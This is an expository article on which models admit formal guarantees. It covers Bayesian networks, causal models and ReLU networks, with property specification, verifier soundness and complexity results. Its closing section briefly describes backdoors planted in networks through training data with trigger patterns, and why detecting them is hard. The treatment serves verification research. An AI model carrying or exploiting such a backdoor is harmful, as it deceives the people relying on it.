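# Which kinds of model allow formal guarantees about their outputs: Bayesian networks, causal models and neural networks in safety analysis

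## Three kinds of model and what counts as a guarantee

A formal guarantee about a model is a statement about its outputs that follows by proof from the model's definition and from stated assumptions. For example, "This autopilot network never advises a climb when another aircraft is directly overhead" would be a guarantee if someone had proved it. Formal verification, the field that produces such proofs, developed around hardware and ordinary programs, and researchers have since extended it to models that learn from data. Nobody writes a trained neural network line by line, but it still follows a precise sequence of instructions, as Bollig points out in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), so proof is possible in principle. Whether a proof is practical may depend on the kind of model. Safety analysts mostly work with Bayesian networks, causal models and neural networks.

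### The models

A Bayesian network describes how likely every combination of values of some variables is. It consists of a directed graph without cycles, with one node per variable, and a table for each node. The table gives the probability of each value of the variable for each combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. To get the probability of a complete assignment, take the matching entry from every table and multiply:

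$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

The graph and tables together specify exactly one distribution, and they do so compactly. For example, a network for a disease with ten yes/no symptoms might have an arrow from the disease to each symptom. A full table over the eleven variables has 2,048 entries, while the network needs only 21 numbers, one for the disease and two for each symptom. This reduction assumes that the symptoms are independent of one another given whether the disease is present.

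The arrows in a Bayesian network need not represent causes. A causal model has the same graph and tables, but its arrows also describe what happens when someone sets a variable from outside, which is called an intervention and written do(X=x). An analyst computes its effect by deleting the arrows into X, fixing X at x and leaving every other table unchanged. *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Han, Chen and Darwiche, 2022) illustrates the difference with a barometer. An observer can predict rain from a falling needle, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause rain. So P(rain | needle low) is high, while P(rain | do(needle low)) equals P(rain). A structural causal model is more detailed. Each variable that has causes is a fixed function of them (a structural equation), and all the randomness comes from the variables without causes.

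A neural network usually has no named variables between its input and its output, only layers of arithmetic. Each layer takes a vector x, computes Ax + b from a weight matrix A and a vector b, and applies an activation function to every component, though the last layer often omits this step. In a ReLU network the activation function is max(0, z), so each unit passes on a positive value unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The whole function therefore consists of linear pieces joined at their edges.

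Bollig gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network with two inputs and three hidden units computes

$$\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)+\max(0,\,x_2)-\max(0,\,-x_2),$$

which is the larger of the two inputs. For (3, 5) the terms are 0, 5 and 0. Bollig then keeps the layout and changes the weights to unremarkable decimals such as 0.33 and 1.13. The new network outputs 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93), so it seems to compute the maximum too, more or less. On (−10, −10) it outputs 0.07.

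### Inputs and outputs

A neural network is a single function with fixed inputs and outputs, whereas a Bayesian network's inputs and outputs depend on the query someone chooses. Any variable can serve as evidence and any other can be predicted. Each query defines a different function, as Choi, Wang and Darwiche (2018) stress in *On the Relative Expressiveness of Bayesian and Neural Networks*. For example, choosing a class variable (the disease) and a set of features (the symptoms) gives the function P(class | features).

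That function still returns a probability, and a machine that has to act needs a yes or a no. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, therefore add a threshold T and define the classifier's decision function:

$$f(\mathbf{x})=1 \text{ if } P(c\mid \mathbf{x})\ge T,\qquad f(\mathbf{x})=0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Many different Bayesian networks can share one decision function. In *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Chan and Darwiche (2012) analyze a network that detects pregnancy from three tests, with a probability threshold of 0.9. Its prior probability of pregnancy is 0.87, but any value from 0.684 up to 0.970 would produce the same decisions. A guarantee about decisions can therefore hold despite errors in the probability tables that would invalidate a guarantee about probabilities, so anyone offering a guarantee for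 a Bayesian network should say which kind it is.

In a causal model, the input can be an action. For each value x, P(y | do(x)) is the probability of outcome y when X is set to x.

The type of input also matters. Yes/no features give a finite number of cases, which doubles with each added feature. A neural network normally takes real numbers, so even a tiny region around one image contains infinitely many inputs, which can't be checked one at a time.

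### Four things that pass for a guarantee

The strongest claim covers every input in a set, however improbable. For a network F, an input set 𝒳 and a property P, it states that P(F, z) is true for all z in 𝒳. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) defines the verification problem in these terms. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) calls such claims "worst-case guarantees" and cites the ACAS Xu benchmark, a family of networks meant to prevent collisions between unmanned and other aircraft.

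Other proofs concern a probability under a stated distribution of inputs. The experiments in *BaB-prob* (2025) add Gaussian noise of small covariance to an input that the neural network classifies correctly, then test whether the network keeps the desired margin with probability at least η. Such proofs can give the exact probability or a bound on it. Bayesian networks routinely give results of this type because their queries return probabilities, but these hold under the distribution that the Bayesian network itself defines. If the real noise is not Gaussian, or the Bayesian network's probability tables are wrong, the theorem is still true but no longer describes the real system.

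A statistical bound comes from sampling and holds with some level of confidence. Suppose engineers draw 3,000 inputs independently from a distribution and the model handles all of them correctly. If its failure rate were 0.001 or more, the probability of seeing no failures would be at most 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05. The engineers can then state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.001. The method doesn't require looking inside the model, so it works for models of any size. But the model may still fail on some inputs, and its failure rate could exceed the bound if the sample was a lucky one. According to the workshop report, such methods can also miss rare events, and the inputs a system meets in use may not follow the assumed distribution.

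An ordinary test result is not a guarantee. Inputs that an engineer picks by hand, or takes from whatever data is available, support no bound because nothing connects them to the untested inputs. For example, Bollig's second network comes within 0.21 of the maximum on the three inputs above but misses it by more than 10 on (−10, −10). A single failed test can still disprove a claim that covers every input.

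### Sound and complete

A verifier is a program that searches for a proof that a property holds or a counterexample showing that it fails. It can report that the property holds, that it fails, or that the result is undecided. A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. A false alarm counts against completeness in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and against soundness in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), though a false assurance violates soundness in both.

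Most practical methods stay sound by overestimating the range of possible outputs. Suppose a network's true outputs over some input set range from 2 to 5, and the property to prove is that the output stays below 6. A method that computes a range of 1 to 5.5 proves the property. If it computes 1 to 7 instead, it must return "unknown" even though the property is true, which is why *FAME* (2026) classes this kind of analysis as incomplete. Underestimating the range is worse. Sampling might find only outputs between 2.3 and 4.7, and a program that treated this as the full range would wrongly certify that the output stays below 4.8.

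The entries in a yearly contest for neural network verifiers cover all of these positions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reproduces the developers' own descriptions of their tools. nnenum is complete for ReLU networks. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple baseline, searches for a counterexample, then computes bounds with one method and with an optimised version of it, and returns "unknown" if the bounds are still too loose. SobolBox estimates the output range from samples and optimisation, and its developer describes its positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV has an option for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one, so a tool that guesses needs 15 correct answers to offset each wrong one.

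A neural network's definition uses exact real numbers, and many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Earlier editions of the contest accepted counterexamples that violated the specification by a small tolerance. In principle, one tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and the judges would have to accept both results. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. If the output misses by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns its points, but its answer cannot count against a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, and the verdict can still depend on numerical details for inputs very close to the boundary.

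### The vocabulary of difficulty

A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in time that grows as a polynomial in the size of the model. Three labels mark problems for which nobody knows such an algorithm:

- **NP-hard**: at least as hard as every problem whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a long list of conditions on three variables each.
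- **coNP-hard**: at least as hard as every problem whose "no" answers have such proofs. "The property holds for every input" has this shape, because one counterexample refutes it.
- **#P-hard**: at least as hard as counting the solutions of such problems, where NP asks only whether there is one. Computing a probability amounts to a weighted count, which is why Bayesian networks run into this label.

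These labels do not specify how slow the best algorithm must be. Many hardness results assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT on n variables needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two theorists, gives the details. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes the hypothesis, using a method that can count the solutions. Both algorithms still take more than polynomial time, so neither makes 3-SAT tractable.

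The labels also describe the worst case, and many Bayesian networks are far from it. The easy ones are largely those with low treewidth, a number that measures how far a graph is from a tree. The graph here links any two variables that appear in the same probability table. We remove the variables one at a time, and before removing each one we link all its remaining neighbours to one another. The treewidth is the largest number of neighbours any variable has when we remove it, using the order that makes this number smallest. A chain has treewidth 1, and so does the disease with its ten symptoms, since we can remove the symptoms first. If all n variables are linked to one another at the start, the treewidth is n − 1.

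The standard exact algorithms eliminate variables one at a time, and each step requires a table over the variable being eliminated and all the variables still connected to it. Han and colleagues give the total time as proportional to n · exp(w) for n variables and an elimination order of width w. The smallest possible width is the treewidth. With yes/no variables, the largest table has four entries when the width is 1 and about two million when it is 20.

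### A shutdown controller

Consider a controller that watches a machine through three yes/no sensors and must decide whether to stop it. A fault has prior probability 0.1. The sensors fire at these rates:

| Sensor | Fires if there is a fault | Fires if there is no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Temperature | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Vibration | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The graph's only arrows run from the fault to each sensor, so the sensors are independent of one another given the state of the machine. The controller shuts the machine down when the probability of a fault, given the three readings, reaches 0.3.

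As it stands, this is a Bayesian network with a threshold. If the arrows also describe what would happen when someone tampers with a sensor or repairs the fault, it is a causal model. It can also be written as a small neural network. Chan and Darwiche show that in a Bayesian network of this shape, the log-odds of the class are a constant plus one weight for each reading, so the decision compares a weighted sum with a threshold, which a single artificial neuron can do. An engineer could also draw it as a decision diagram, a graph that tests one sensor at a time and ends in "shut down" or "keep running".

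All these versions make the same decision on every reading, but some may be easier to reason about than others. For instance, we may want to know that an extra alarm can never cancel a shutdown. Shih and colleagues note that this property, monotonicity, is generally difficult to decide for a Bayesian network classifier, whereas on a decision diagram with yes/no variables the check takes time quadratic in the size of the diagram. They also prove that producing the diagram can be NP-hard, even from a network with a structure as simple as this one's. Choi and colleagues expect functions built from models to offer "the potential for more direct formal guarantees on behavior". Does changing the form of a decision function make it easier to prove things about, or is the difficulty inherent in the function and only moved to a different stage of the work?

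## Stating the property to be guaranteed

Whatever form a model takes, nobody can prove anything about it without an exact statement to prove. "The controller should stop the machine when something is wrong" is only a wish. To turn it into a property, an engineer has to specify which inputs it covers and what the output must be for each of them. Many properties then fit one pattern, which Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, carry over from ordinary program verification:

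$$\forall x.\; P(x)\Rightarrow Q(x,f(x))$$

For every input x that meets the premise P, the input and its output together must meet the conclusion Q.

### The common forms

Most work on neural networks concerns local robustness, which means that no small change to one particular input changes its class. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, write it for a network F that gives every class a score and puts x in class i:

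$$\forall x'.\;\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x')_i>F(x')_j \text{ for all } j\ne i$$

The distance here is the largest change to any single component. If x is an image with grey values from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, all pixels may change at once, each by up to 0.1.

Requiring the same for every x in the input domain makes no sense for a classifier, as *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) points out. If the inputs vary continuously and the network uses more than one class, there is a boundary between classes, and two inputs on opposite sides of it can be as close together as we like. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem by comparing scores instead of classes, requiring that any two inputs within δ of each other receive scores within ε of each other.

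An output limit requires a numerical output to stay within a range, a ≤ F(x) ≤ b, for every input x in a region 𝒳. An if-then rule requires a particular decision for every input that meets its conditions. *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks* (Stepka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski, 2024) uses rules of the form "if X₁ ≥ t₁ and X₂ ≥ t₂, then Y = c" for Bayesian networks with a decision threshold, so such rules aren't specific to neural networks.

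Monotonicity compares two inputs:

$$\forall x,x'.\; x\le x' \Rightarrow f(x)\le f(x')$$

Seshia and colleagues give the example of a loan application. If one applicant earns more than another and they are otherwise alike, the first should get the loan whenever the second does. No single decision can violate this property, so a verifier has to reason about two runs of the model together.

The two remaining forms involve probabilities. The first bounds the probability of a bad output: P(F(x) is bad) ≤ p, for x drawn from a stated distribution. The second bounds the probability of harm under an intervention: P(harm | do(X=x)) ≤ p, for every permitted action x. This second bound requires a causal model that includes harm as a variable.

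### Three wishes for the shutdown controller

Let p, t and v be 1 when the pressure, temperature and vibration sensors fire and 0 when they don't, and let f(p, t, v) = 1 mean "shut down". The wish "if any two sensors fire, shut down" becomes

$$p+t+v\ge 2\;\Rightarrow\; f(p,t,v)=1,$$

which covers four of the eight possible readings. The English sentence leaves open whether "two" includes three. If an engineer wrote p + t + v = 2 instead, a controller that kept the machine running with all three alarms sounding could pass.

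"The decision is monotone" means that f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever every sensor that fires in x also fires in x′. We only need to compare the 12 pairs of readings that differ in one sensor, because we can get from x to x′ by adding alarms one at a time.

"At most 20% of faults are missed" is a statement about probability:

$$P(f=0\mid \text{fault})=\sum_{x:\,f(x)=0}P(x\mid\text{fault})\le 0.2$$

It is easy to write P(fault | f = 0) ≤ 0.2 by mistake. A controller that never stops the machine misses every fault but still satisfies that version, because the prior probability of a fault is only 0.1.

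The property can also involve an intervention. Suppose a technician unplugs the pressure sensor, so that it always reads 0, and we want to limit the probability of an undetected fault to 0.05. The property is then P(fault and f = 0 | do(p = 0)) ≤ 0.05. Conditioning on p = 0 would give the wrong probability, because a reading of 0 from a working sensor lowers the probability of a fault from 0.1 to about 0.012, while unplugging the sensor leaves it at 0.1.

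### How engineers write properties of neural networks

The ACAS Xu networks are the standard example. Katz and colleagues describe 45 of them, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder) in feet, the angle θ to the intruder and the intruder's heading ψ in radians, both relative to the network's own aircraft, and the speeds of the two aircraft in feet per second. It returns a score for each of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" (COC) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

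Their property φ₃ concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and approaching. In that case COC must not have the lowest score:

$$\begin{aligned}&1500\le\rho\le1800,\;\; -0.06\le\theta\le0.06,\;\; \psi\ge3.10,\;\; v_{\text{own}}\ge980,\;\; v_{\text{int}}\ge960\\ &\Rightarrow\; y_{\text{COC}}>\min(\text{the other four scores})\end{aligned}$$

Katz and colleagues apply the property to 42 of the networks, leaving out the three for which the previous advisory was COC and loss of vertical separation is at least 60 seconds away.

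The formula is much narrower than the sentence. It counts an intruder as "directly ahead" only if it is within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead. Headings run from −π to π, so ψ ≥ 3.10 includes an intruder flying almost exactly the opposite way at 3.12 but excludes the mirror-image case at −3.12. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover the remaining distance in less than a second. A proof of φ₃ would rule out one clearly wrong advisory, but it would not show that the right one comes early enough to help.

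Verifiers read such properties in a common format, VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample: it asserts the premise together with the opposite of the conclusion. In version 2.0, after a line with the version number, φ₃ could look like this for a network that takes its inputs in the order and units above:

```
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input X real [5])
  (declare-output Y real [5]))
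(assert (>= X[0] 1500.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1800.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -0.06))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.06))
(assert (>= X[2] 3.10))
(assert (<= X[2] 3.141592))
(assert (>= X[3] 980.0))
(assert (>= X[4] 960.0))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[2]))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[3]))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[4]))
```

The last four lines require COC, here Y[0], to have the lowest score. Any input that satisfies all the assertions at once is a counterexample, and the property holds if no such input exists.

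Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 of VNN-LIB on *vnn-list*, a mailing list for the field, on 14 December 2025. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so tools accepted incompatible variants of it, and it had no way to specify the type of number. In version 2.0, the word "real" in the file above lets a verifier assume exact arithmetic, but the result may then be wrong for the deployed network. Anyone who wants to avoid that risk can write "float32" instead.

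Version 1.0 also allowed only one network with one input and one output. To state monotonicity, engineers had to merge two copies of a network into a single file, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed. Version 2.0 lets them declare a second network "equal-to" the first, and a verifier can reuse results from one copy for the other. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 contest came with a 2.0 version, though tools used 1.0 when they didn't support a construct. The new grammar still consists of comparisons, arithmetic, "and" and "or". It has no notation for a probability distribution, so engineers can't use it to state the 20% limit on missed faults.

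### How a property goes wrong

Experts can write properties that are wrong or incomplete, and properties learned from data can be spurious, as *AutoSpec* (2024) notes. A verifier won't detect these errors, because it checks only whether the model satisfies the formula it is given.

Sometimes no input meets the premise. For example, an engineer might write φ₃'s lower bound on heading in degrees, as 178 instead of 3.10. No heading is both at least 178 and at most 3.141592, so the file has no solution, which counts as a proof under the contest's rules. The result would be the same for any network. A simple check is to delete the assertions about the output and run the query again. If there is still no solution, no input meets the premise.

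A mistake in the stated property can be less obvious than a wrong unit. Stepka and colleagues count a feature as monotonic if the decision flips at most once as the feature rises, in either direction. Their check searches for three increasing values of the feature at which the decision goes high-low-high or low-high-low. This works for a credit score. But a yes/no sensor has only two values, so the search never finds a violation, and a controller in which a pressure alarm cancels a shutdown would pass the check.

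Other properties, such as local robustness around a single labelled example, cover only the neighbourhoods of known data. Geng and colleagues call this practice "data as specification", and *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) describes it as "extremely overfitted". Counting how many new inputs fall inside the verified regions exposes the problem. On MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, Geng and colleagues report that neighbourhoods of the training images covered 0% of the test images. In their example, a changed version of a training image of a 1, only 0.2 away from the original, is classified as an 8. Any region that a verifier can certify around the original must therefore be smaller than that, while a genuine new 1 lies further away.

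They propose describing a class by which of the network's ReLU units are active. Verified patterns covered up to 84% of the test images. But the patterns come from the network, so the proof shows only that the network will classify an image as a 1, not that the image is a 1. Their paper shows a test image that fits the verified pattern for 1 but is labeled 7.

A property can also use a proxy for the condition that matters. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a second trained network g to express conditions on images. For a driving network f, the property might require f to output "decelerate" whenever g detects a stop sign. If g misses a sign, the property doesn't cover that image and f may accelerate. Testing g on labelled images helps estimate how often this happens, but the guarantee about stop signs then depends on a test result.

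Counterexamples can also show that the property is wrong rather than the model. Katz and colleagues' φ₂ requires that COC is never the worst advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. They found violations in 35 networks but judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. They may well be right, but a property gives little protection if engineers drop it after seeing the result.

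### Why "causes no harm" does not fit the pattern

Each ACAS Xu input is a named physical quantity, so an engineer can express "the intruder is directly ahead" as ranges of input values. A camera image, however, consists of brightness values. To state that a car brakes for every pedestrian, an engineer needs a premise P(x) that is true of exactly those images that show a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to write one. Seshia and colleagues conclude that for tasks that mimic human perception, a formal specification is "very hard, if not impossible" to write. According to Geng and colleagues, specifying the right answer over raw inputs is no easier than programming the recognition task by hand. Engineers train networks largely because that programming is so difficult.

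Text has the same problem. Geng and colleagues ask whether two sentences that differ by one synonym should count as the same, and harm is much harder to define than similarity. Harm is also hard to express in the conclusion Q, because Q can refer only to the input and the output. Whether an answer about drug doses harms anyone depends on who reads it and what they do next, neither of which is in the input or the output.

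One response is to specify the whole system instead. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that a formal specification of the learned component may be unnecessary. For an automatic braking system, Seshia and colleagues write

$$\mathbf{G}\,[\text{vehicle moving}\Rightarrow \text{dist}(x_{\text{vehicle}},x_{\text{object}})>\Delta],$$

where G means "at all times". The formula doesn't mention pixels. To prove it, however, one needs a model of the road, the other traffic and the camera, and the result depends on that world model. Nor does it yield a property of the network alone. Seshia and colleagues have derived constraints on the network's inputs from such formulas, but they describe these as guidance on where to look for counterexamples.

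The other response is that many useful properties can be stated without defining harm. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* accepts that a deep learning model cannot be completely specified and recommends stating conditions that are necessary for correct behaviour. For example, a bank can require that a higher income never causes an applicant to be refused a loan, without defining a good loan. This approach seems right to the extent that violating a condition reveals a real fault, but meeting the condition proves much less. Seshia and colleagues add that robustness properties treat all misclassifications alike, although some hardly affect the system and others could cause a crash.

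The shutdown controller shows that necessary conditions may not be sufficient. A controller that stops the machine on every reading is useless, yet it meets all three requirements: it shuts down when two sensors fire, no extra alarm ever cancels a shutdown, and it misses no faults. The engineer has to add a limit on false alarms, such as P(f = 1 | no fault) ≤ 0.1, and the first three formulas give no sign that this limit is missing.

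## How hard the question is for each kind of model

After writing the formulas, an engineer has to check whether the model satisfies them, and the number of cases can grow very quickly with the size of the model. The shutdown controller has only eight possible readings. The full table over eleven variables has 2,048 entries, but one over a fault and 40 sensors has about 2.2 trillion. A computer that processes a billion entries per second would finish the 40-sensor table in 37 minutes, but a table with 80 sensors would take it about 77 million years.

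Good methods avoid checking cases one at a time. Complexity results describe how well any such method can do on the worst inputs, and by this measure the question is hard for both Bayesian networks and neural networks.

### Bayesian networks

The basic query asks for P(x | e), the probability of a value x given evidence e, which is the ratio of P(x, e) to P(e) (Rosenkrantz, Marathe and colleagues, 2014, *Bayesian Inference in Treewidth-Bounded Graphical Models Without Indegree Constraints*). P(e) is the sum of the probabilities of every complete assignment that agrees with the evidence, and P(x, e) is the sum over those that also agree with x. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that the problem is NP-hard. Dan Roth proved in 1996 that a variant is #P-complete, meaning it is #P-hard and also no harder than counting. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) recount both results in *The Necessity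 of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* and give a construction that shows where the difficulty comes from.

The construction turns a puzzle into a Bayesian network. Their example has four variables, each with the value a, b or c, and four lists of permitted pairs:

| Variables | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| X₁, X₂ | aa, ba |
| X₂, X₃ | ab, ba, bc, cb |
| X₃, X₄ | ba, bb |
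| X₁, X₄ | aa, ab, ba, ca |

Each variable becomes a node without parents, and its three values have probability 1/3 each. Each list becomes a node with two of the variables as parents, which is true if their values form a permitted pair and false otherwise. Further nodes combine these with "and", until a final node A is true exactly when all four pairs are permitted. The first list forces X₂ = a, and the second then forces X₃ = b. Only three of the 81 assignments satisfy every list (aaba, aabb and baba), so P(A = true) = 3/81. The exact value of P(A = true) gives the number of solutions, and knowing only whether it is above zero is enough to tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

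Approximating the probability can also be hard. An estimate within a factor of two of the true probability is zero only if the true probability is zero, so computing one also shows whether there is a solution. A bound on the absolute error is easier to achieve, at least when no variables have been observed. If an engineer simulates the network about 18,500 times, the share of runs in which A is true will be within 0.01 of the true probability with 95% confidence.

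Approximation becomes hard again when we condition on evidence. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby (1993, cited by Rosenkrantz and colleagues) proved that it is NP-hard even to guarantee an absolute error below 1/2. To see why, suppose we had a method with that guarantee. We could use it to solve a puzzle with yes/no variables by taking A = true as the evidence and estimating the probability that X₁ = 1. If the estimate is above 1/2, the true value can't be 0, so some solution has X₁ = 1 and we fix that value. Otherwise the true value can't be 1, and we fix X₁ = 0. Doing this for each variable in turn finds a solution if there is one. Simple simulation fails when the evidence is rare, because it discards every run that contradicts the evidence and hardly any runs remain. This matters for safety analysts, who often have to decide what to conclude from several alarms that almost never sound together.

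Many networks avoid these difficulties because their treewidth is low, so exact inference takes time linear in the network's size. For example, a network in which one fault has arrows to 40 sensors has treewidth 1 and needs only 81 probabilities. The same holds for interventions on a causal model whose tables are known, since an intervention only deletes arrows, which can't raise the treewidth.

The direction of the arrows matters a lot, though. If 40 possible causes all point to one alarm, the alarm's table needs about 1.1 trillion entries and the treewidth is 40. Rosenkrantz and colleagues show that such a network can still be manageable if the alarm depends only on how many causes are present, because 41 numbers can then replace the table. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time if every table has this symmetric form and the graph has bounded treewidth, measured without linking a node's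 parents to one another. They also prove that neither condition is enough alone. Inference is #P-hard even when the arrows form a tree if the tables can be any that have a short description. With unbounded treewidth, it is intractable even if all the tables are symmetric.

Memory may be a limit as well as time. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) suggests, based on a recent conjecture, that deterministic algorithms need memory exponential in the treewidth.

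A single query on a Bayesian network with low treewidth takes little computation, but a property may cover every possible combination of sensor readings, and 40 binary sensors have 1.1 trillion combinations. A decision diagram would handle all the combinations together, but Shih and colleagues proved that producing one can be NP-hard.

### ReLU networks

For a ReLU network, the basic question is whether any input in a given region violates the property. Once we fix which hidden units are active (not outputting zero), the network is a linear function, and linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether that case contains a violation.

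A network with 40 hidden ReLU units can have 1.1 trillion combinations of active and inactive units. It is easy to confirm a violation given the right combination, so deciding whether one exists is in NP. Katz and colleagues proved that this problem is also NP-hard, which makes it NP-complete and makes deciding whether the property holds coNP-complete. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later repaired flaws in the NP-hardness proof and extended the result to networks with a single hidden layer.

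Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a compact way to write a 3-SAT formula as a network. A formula is a list of clauses such as "X₁ or not X₂ or X₃", and each of the three parts of a clause is a literal. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. A literal has the value x if it is a plain variable and 1 − x if it is a negated one. For a clause whose literals have the values a, b and c, four ReLU units compute

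$$\tfrac23\left[\max(0,a-\tfrac12)+\max(0,b-\tfrac12)+\max(0,c-\tfrac12)\right]-\max\left(0,\tfrac{a+b+c}{3}-\tfrac13\right)$$

The first three units reward each true literal, and the fourth takes back the excess when more than one is true:

| True literals | First three units, weighted | Fourth unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

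The output is thus 1/3 if any literal is true and 0 if none is. Inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, and with all three literals at 1/2 the output is −1/6. The full network adds up the outputs for all m clauses, and Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the total. The largest possible output is therefore (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave false.

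A complete verifier for ReLU networks can solve every 3-SAT problem. For example, one formula consists of the eight clauses that contain X₁, X₂ and X₃ with every combination of negations. Each assignment makes exactly one clause false, so the 32-unit network that encodes the formula never outputs more than 7/3. If some assignment satisfied all eight clauses, the maximum would be 8/3. A verifier that proves the output never exceeds 2.5 therefore proves that the formula has no solution.

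### Whether noise makes the weights easier

Trained weights are never simple fractions like 2/3 and 1/3, so the hard networks might depend on exact values that don't occur in practice. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programming is slow on contrived problems but fast on average after small random changes to them.

Soltanalian tests the idea by adding independent Gaussian noise to every weight and bias, with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. In a large network, the errors from many weights add up and could hide the difference of 1/3 that a single clause makes. The proof therefore starts from formulas that either have a solution or leave at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. Telling these two types apart is still NP-hard. The maximum output is m/3 for the first type and at most 0.3m for the second. With a threshold halfway between, the noise has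 to shift the output by about 0.017m to change the verdict. Its average effect is at most about 0.009m, and the probability that it changes the verdict is at most e^(−m/8).

It follows that no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time on the noisy version of every network, unless randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem in NP. This result concerns the worst-case choice of network before noise is added, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

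### Smaller regions, fewer inputs and fewer layers

Verifying a neural network remains hard in the worst case even when the input region is small. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that verification is coNP-hard for networks with two layers and one output, over any input region that contains an open set, such as a tiny ball.

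Even with few inputs, like the five of ACAS Xu, a deep network may have too many linear pieces to check by enumerating them and solving a linear program on each. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers including the output layer, and n units in each hidden layer has at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) pieces. For five inputs and one hidden layer of 50 units, that is 50⁵, or about 310 million. The ACAS Xu networks have six hidden layers of 50 units, which raises the bound to 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. The true number may be far smaller, but nobody could enumerate anything near 10⁵¹ pieces.

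If both d and ℓ are fixed, this running time is polynomial in n, but the exponent grows with both. A better algorithm would take time f(d) · N^c, where N is the size of the network and c doesn't depend on d. A problem that has such an algorithm is called fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT. Froese, Grillo and Skutella found one for a different question, whether a single ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output. Its running time is (d + 1)^d times a polynomial in N. When d = 5, the first factor is 7,776, however many units the layer has.

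Neural network verification almost certainly has no fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) algorithm when the parameter is the number of inputs. An FPT algorithm runs in time f(k) · n^c, where k is the parameter, n is the size of the problem and c is a constant. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) proved that no such algorithm exists if FPT ≠ W[1]. Under this assumption, no FPT algorithm solves the Clique problem, which asks whether a graph with n vertices contains k vertices that are all linked to one another. They reduced a version of Clique to verifying a two-layer network whose number of inputs is proportional to k, so an FPT algorithm for verification would give one for Clique.

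Limiting only the number of inputs or only the number of layers is therefore not enough to make the problem tractable. Even with a constant number of inputs, the problem is NP-hard if the number of layers can grow. Approximating the maximum output within any constant factor is also hard, in both senses.

### Other questions about a network

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies checking whether a ReLU network is monotonic, and whether two such networks compute the same function, as coNP-complete, like ordinary verification.

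Looking for a backdoor is harder. An attacker plants a backdoor through the training data so that a certain trigger pattern changes the network's behaviour. A verifier has to decide whether there is a trigger that works for all inputs, and combining "there is" with "for all" puts the problem one level above NP, even if the trigger can only take a limited set of values. If the weights are uncertain, for example because a memory fault might change them, verification is as hard as solving systems of polynomial equations over the real numbers. This holds even for networks without ReLU units, because the unknown weights of successive layers multiply one another.

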